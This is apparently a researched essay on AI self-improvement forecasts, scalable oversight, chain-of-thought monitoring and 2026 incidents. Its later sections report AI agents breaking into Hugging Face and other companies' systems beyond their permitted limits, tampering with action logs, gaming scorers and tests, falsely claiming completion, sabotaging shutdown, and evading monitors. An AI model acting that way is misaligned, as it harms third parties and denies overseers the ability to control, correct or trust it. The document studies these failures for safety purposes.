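Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Anthropic staff put their own gain at roughly fourfold, according to the document the company published with Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that an influential study of AI tools from early 2025 found that the tools made experienced programmers less productive. They find the size of the gains hard to interpret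 but think the upward trend is clear.

AI has improved at research decisions as well as at writing code. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on such decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Further improvement would weaken the argument that people will remain the bottleneck because AI lacks research taste.

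METR's time horizon, the most widely used outside measure, is the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. They suggest that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take people several months.

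Small differences in the trend have large effects on this kind of forecast. Suppose a system had a horizon of 16 hours in mid-2026. If the horizon then doubled every three months, it would reach about 4,100 hours, or two working years, by mid-2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 170 hours, or one working month, by the same date. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons.

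The time horizon is also a poor guide to an explosion in general intelligence. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

### Why the loop is not yet self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to accelerate its own progress. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

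Their calculation follows a 1% increase in research effort round the loop:

1. The extra effort eventually makes the software about 1% more efficient, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This amounts to assuming that r is 1.
2. Software that is 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.
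3. For the loop to accelerate, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by more than 1%.
4. Each full point must therefore increase research effort by more than 1%/0.065, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

To test whether AI raises researchers' productivity by the threshold of 15% per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody had then shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain. With METR's highest figure, a twofold gain, the increase is only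 about 4% per point.

The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.39, as in the worked example, an increase of about 11% per point would reach it. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution of each point is growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the average is compatible with a much stronger loop at the end. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

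Better data could narrow the range considerably. Outsiders do not know how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, or how efficient their latest training methods are. Some uncertainty would remain even if the companies published all this. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an unlimited explosion, because the returns may change later.

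### Fast and slow forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave one of the shortest recent timelines. In May 2026, he estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028.

In a study published in August 2025, METR asked whether effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 8%. These answers are compatible with Clark's, since a system might be able to build its successor but no faster than people do now. They also predate most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

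Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about its size. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress after full automation with a fixed supply of chips. It concludes that AI could easily progress more than 3 times as fast over a year as it has in recent years, and might progress more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. Forethought warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

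*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts slower progress, with AI becoming reliable at many tasks it could barely do before but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. The mathematical results of 2026 already cast some doubt on that prediction. A reply on Interconnects argues that automated researchers could speed up the field if they were better than people at the whole job of AI research. But it predicts that superhuman AI programmers would make AI research only about 3 times as fast, a smaller speedup than the one assumed in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement.

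Events outside the laboratory could slow AI's self-improvement. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If software progress depends on a growing supply of chips, such cancellations slow it, and the economy may eventually be too small to keep paying for that growth.

Progress might also accelerate only in certain abilities, which Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term than acceleration across the board. They expect the fastest gains in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slower gains in messier fields. This would reduce the effect on the economy, but it is less reassuring about control. An attacker can quickly tell whether a hack has worked, so AI could improve quickly at hacking too.

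AI could also advance too fast for humans to oversee without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in chips grows about 2.5 times, and software becomes about 3 times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about tenfold a year. They think the trend might continue until at least the end of the decade, which would mean a 1,000-fold increase even if AI never sped up its own development.

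## Whether people can oversee systems more capable than they are

Fast progress would be less dangerous if people could reliably check the work of systems that outperform them. This is difficult because they must judge work they could not have done themselves. People often manage it, as when a mathematician follows a proof she would never have found. If the proof is in a formal language, even a simple computer program can verify it line by line. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it, so it hardly matters how much more capable the prover is than the checker.

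A research plan is harder to check. Suppose an AI system proposes spending a year and a billion dollars on a new training method. The company can find out whether this was wise only after it has spent the money. Until then, a reviewer has to judge whether the experiments are relevant and whether the plan leaves anything out, and the system may be better at both than the reviewer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls tasks with clear tests of success "crisp" and other tasks "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can easily tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance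 that supposedly carried light waves, without good evidence for it. Later experiments and a better theory corrected them, but a mistaken judgement about the safety of a superintelligence might be corrected only by a disaster.

Training can make such mistakes harder to find. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that get high ratings. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) points out that these ratings may stop being informative once a model is about as good as its supervisors. And if the raters all miss the same kind of error, training rewards the model for making it.

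### Debate, weak supervisors and chains

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that should keep working as AI systems overtake the people or models that check them. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge:

1. The judge asks a question that they cannot answer reliably alone.
2. One system defends an answer, and the other defends the opposite answer.
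3. Over several rounds, each attacks the other's argument until they disagree about a point small enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge rules on that point, and training rewards the winner.

Debate should work if lies are harder to defend than to refute. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, the opponent only has to point to that step, and the judge only has to check that one. But the opponent has to find the error, and the judge has to recognise it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, add that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Debate is also better suited to mathematical arguments, which fail if one step fails, than to judging whether a model is safe. That judgement depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and often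 no single piece decides it.

Another method is to train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and hope that the model outperforms the supervisor. This could work because the strong model may already have learned the relevant skill, so the answers only need to show it which skill to use. Researchers can test the idea by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They train a strong model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes, and compare it with a copy trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, the copy scores 90%, and the strong model trained on the small model's answers scores 75%, the method has recovered half of the gap between the small model and the copy.

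OpenAI researchers introduced this test in 2023. Their strong models usually outperformed their weak supervisors, but recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. A strong model can ignore a supervisor's random mistakes more easily than consistent ones, which it may learn to reproduce. Researchers also need correct answers to measure how much of the gap a model has recovered, and nobody may have those answers for the tasks that matter most for superintelligence.

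Developers could also extend oversight in stages. People would check a system slightly more capable than the ones they already trust and, if it passes, use it to help check a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed. If each of ten stages has a 90% chance of succeeding, and they fail independently, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. Smaller increases in capability make each stage safer but require more stages.

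### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, the weaker player's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With a lead of 400 points, this is 1/11, so the stronger side wins about ten times in eleven.

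They rated each model separately on each side of each game. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher, using a chain of intermediate systems where that helped.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
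|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These results do not follow directly from the ten-in-eleven rule, because the 400 points measure general ability. People would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven, but its success in a game depends on how much general ability helps each side. The debate result looks best but is probably the least reassuring, because a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. As the gap grows beyond 400 points, overseers generally do worse, and the debate judge's success rate approaches 50%.

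Engels and colleagues also found some grounds for optimism in the games. In their main debate experiment, more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than inspectors because stronger models more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked. When a flaw did work, inspectors were no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it.

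A chain can help a lot if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating. A system with 800 more points of general ability than the overseer would then lead the game by 400 points. The formula in Engels and colleagues gives the following results for chains of different lengths.

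| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four links are best in this example, but the chain still fails two-thirds of the time. If evading oversight is easier than overseeing when both sides are equally capable, extra links only add opportunities to fail, so a single link is best. Developers should therefore look for checking methods that favour the overseer, such as requiring a system to submit work in a form that is easy to verify.

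Yampolskiy's point that safeguards have to hold indefinitely applies here too, because developers would have to repeat the process for every new generation of AI. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing permanently, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half after seven generations. At four months per generation, that would take a little over two years.

These estimates come from simple games and are not the odds of controlling a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries, tested individual steps, and used those results to calculate how chains of steps would perform. In a real chain, several steps might fail together, or people might catch a failure before it became permanent. Developers have also provided little evidence from practice. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated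 AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a leading AI company has used scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

If people can't solve these problems in time, AI systems might help. In August 2026, Anthropic published an encouraging test of this, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests.

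Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the research literature, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model with it. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests of the fault and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, to find out whether the agents had changed the model's behaviour or only raised its scores on the tests they could see.

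The agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

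Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the best AI method was selected from about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these cases, but a system that tried harder to avoid detection might be more difficult to catch.

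In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This resembles one small step in a chain of oversight. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve performance on that kind of audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the score is weak evidence of the model's overall alignment.

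Bowkis and colleagues had argued three months earlier that success on such tasks would not settle whether AI systems can safely take over alignment research. Someone still has to decide whether the tests measure the right thing, and whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next model is safe to use. Human judgement is least reliable on fuzzy tasks like these. Bowkis and colleagues think the work could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system sabotages it.

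People can misjudge whether a system is safe when they combine evidence from several studies. If ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and their possible errors are unrelated, all ten are unlikely to be wrong. But if every study relies on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that invalidates them all, ten more studies that assume it cannot reduce that risk. Automated researchers are especially likely to share hidden assumptions, because many of them are copies of one model.

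Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make kinds of errors that no human colleague would make, or produce so much work that reviewers hurry through it. There are already signs of trouble on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could easily detect those cases because they knew that the tasks were impossible.

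Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose tasks to which it largely does not apply, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Their study is good evidence that AI can repair faults people already know how to measure. Such repair cannot help with a fault that no test covers, and new faults may first appear in the most capable systems. Serious faults may also appear only during days of independent work, which would make each experiment much slower than a 30-minute training run. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

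Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments that could test their concerns directly without a superintelligence. The first would use questions that an expert can judge but a novice cannot, and measure whether an oversight method helps novices reach the expert's answer. In the second, one team would use an AI agent to plant errors in a body of research, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance.

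Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who also works on game theory, doubts that people should ever hand alignment research over to AI completely. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he points out that building the system that takes over this research would be people's last piece of alignment work, and they would have to get it right without knowing what kinds of AI would follow. He thinks handing the research over would be better than nothing if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He also doubts that human approval would be much of a safeguard, since judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant "high-risk".

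### Reading a model's reasoning

Pachocki wants a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as well as its results. A second model can search this text for signs of deception or forbidden plans. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this method to work:

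1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The text is in language people can read.
3. It reflects the process that actually produced the answer.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions alone.

Any of these can fail. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning during training, for example, a model may learn to leave it out of the text without changing what it does. A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still not do so honestly. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures on tasks that models could not do without written reasoning, although the experiments involved harmless behaviour and models with at most 31 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

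When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast lists scores for this control of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

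OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

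*GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra has become harder to monitor but argues that the evidence does not justify OpenAI's claims about hidden reasoning. It also argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The drop in flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. Because Astra is also harder to monitor, the drop is weaker evidence of good alignment than it would otherwise be.

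Other models besides Astra have this problem. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning is still readable and informative. This may be because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. News reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs information through the same layers of the model several times before producing the next piece of text. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

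*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Doubling the number of loops from four to eight left one model's average monitorability score at about 75% and lowered another's from 73.5% to 71.3%. The decline was clearer on some tasks when researchers told the models to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor. The results suggest that looping need not ruin monitoring in ordinary use, but they may not apply to Astra, which is much larger.

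Developers knew they might lose this method. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling it valuable but "fragile". Davies and Bearman want developers to report a measure for each of the five conditions and give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published only some of the measures, though every measure had been reported by at least one company. Publication would make a decline easier to see but might not stop one. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, received heavy criticism and still released the model.

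### Testing whether staff understand what AI has built

Oversight may fail long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand, because AI already produces more than people can read. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Even if a company requires a person to approve every code change, there may be nobody who knows what the changes do.

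Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public programming projects related to AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor produced nearly tripled. Meanwhile, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clearer code may need fewer of them, and companies may review their private code differently. But the decline is large enough to be a reason to test people's understanding directly.

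They propose a comprehension audit, which works much like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors inside the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people must then attend a meeting at short notice and answer questions for perhaps 90 minutes about what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

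No individual has to understand everything, but at least one person must be able to answer for each important part. The auditors do not expect anyone to explain exactly why a large model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the auditors confirm the team has fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. To discourage concealment, the company must not punish individuals for poor answers.

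Auditors would not have to examine everything. If a proportion *f* of the work would fail an audit and they choose *n* pieces at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits when a quarter of the work would fail, but 90 when only 5% would. When failures are that rare, auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that received little human review.

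Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company, and its grading standards are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and staff may prepare convincing answers about work they did not understand when they approved it. Bodkin and colleagues try to limit these problems with an independent review board, short notice and unscripted questions. They think outside rules that bind all competing companies would best protect the audits from commercial pressure.

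A team can also understand its work well and still be wrong about whether it is safe. The audits would mainly prevent companies from building on work that no person understands. This would tie the pace of AI research to the pace of human learning, so a company that took the audits seriously would lose some of the speed of automated research. If AI systems began to produce important work that no expert could explain even after careful study, the audits could not help people oversee it, but they would require the company to stop.

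## What AI agents have done outside their permitted limits

In 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents they were running had broken into, or tried to break into, other people's systems. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to attack a practice target to find out how dangerous the model is. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how agents behave when asked to attack something than of how they behave in ordinary work.

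### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known security flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

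Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that on the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

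The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They held back from submitting them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such check, so submitting the flags would have given them a perfect score. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the check they believed was there, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked.

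On 11 July, AI agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems. More than 90% of the agents then active on the message board quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total. They ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of a server to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

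Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### How people found out

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the breach after an alert about its own systems led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced some of these credentials.

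Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that there were earlier chances to intervene. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages, and one tried to reach the internet to finish a spreadsheet task. An internal team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after agents overloaded a shared service, OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet see the significance of the messages.

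### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 were trying to help other agents. An agent could have several goals, and for about 60% the main one was learning about the scorer.

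The agents often recognised that they were doing something their operators had not intended, though none of this suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Among about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

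At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks but seldom about hiding from people. This may be little reassurance, since a false record also misleads people who read it.

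Some agents also took risks that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the result. This behavior is hard to explain by a drive to survive, which people sometimes read into the argument that a system has a reason to avoid shutdown. But many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.

These conclusions about motive have several weaknesses. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their account, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

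OpenAI's explanation starts with training, where the research model had learned to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. Some training tasks were faulty, and agents that went out of bounds to complete them still received a reward. In one, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run, while unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

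### Breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. Anthropic had so far reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

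Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests, they did have access, and they took real systems for part of the exercise. The three models involved reacted differently to signs of the truth:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
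- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic reports that it found no other cases as severe, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

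### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American reports that AISI had tested seven models, so the other five took no such actions.

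In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions. Monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and AISI's staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

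Agents exceeded their permitted limits in about 8% of AISI's runs, compared with roughly one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first review. These rates are not directly comparable because the tests differed, and many of Anthropic's agents may never have come across an open route to the internet.

### Incidents since September

In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had bypassed the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files, but nobody found patient records among them. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) describes two other cases from training or testing. Agents entered a research organisation's non-public data in one and altered a third party's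 database in the other. A further incident that month led to a pause at OpenAI that Altman and Brockman later described as costly.

Since then, most reports have concerned attacks that used AI agents. In October, agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis disclosed that an outside attacker had used AI agents to reach customers' names and email addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*). In December, The Hacker News reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent, and that related attacks had obtained cloud credentials at two other companies (*Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly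 Breaches Two Other Companies*, 2026).

These attacks show what agents can do, but an agent that breaks into a company on its operator's orders is under that operator's control. The attacks would be evidence of loss of control only if it turned out that nobody had ordered them.

### Experiments on shutdown and concealment

A single incident cannot show how common a behaviour is, and seldom shows what caused it. To find out, researchers have to repeat a situation many times and change one condition at a time.

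Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested whether language models would resist being shut down in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, first published in 2025. They gave 13 models simple mathematics problems and announced partway through that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of trials even though the instructions forbade it. The results depended heavily on how clearly the researchers worded the instruction and where they put it.

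Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when told that allowing it mattered more than finishing the task. This suggests that those models were trying to finish the task under conflicting instructions, rather than to preserve themselves. It does not explain why some models in the larger study interfered after being explicitly told not to. The danger also remains, because a system that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task is just as hard to stop as one that does so to survive.

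*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 13% of tests. After the researchers trained it to reason about written rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and this recognition itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

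Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. More recently, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI compared how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests with the light instructions it uses for research and with the instructions and software it gives customers. The customer setup could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and no outside group has yet confirmed it.

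A reduction that large may still leave many failures. If an agent went out of bounds in 5% of difficult tasks without these measures, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate down to one task in 2,000. A company that ran a million such tasks a day would still have 500 failures a day.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, agents already treat limits as obstacles, and greater capability will make this worse. Training rewards a system for results, so when the permitted method is blocked, the system looks for another and treats any rule against it as one more problem to solve. A more capable system would find more methods and hide them better. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of agents escaping containment, and warn that stronger systems might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure as networks that are hard to contain. Ajeya Cotra,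 one of the investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and wrote that there might not be another.

On the other reading, these were badly configured tests of systems that developers had trained to persist, and people noticed the problem and stopped it. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages from other agents. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious.

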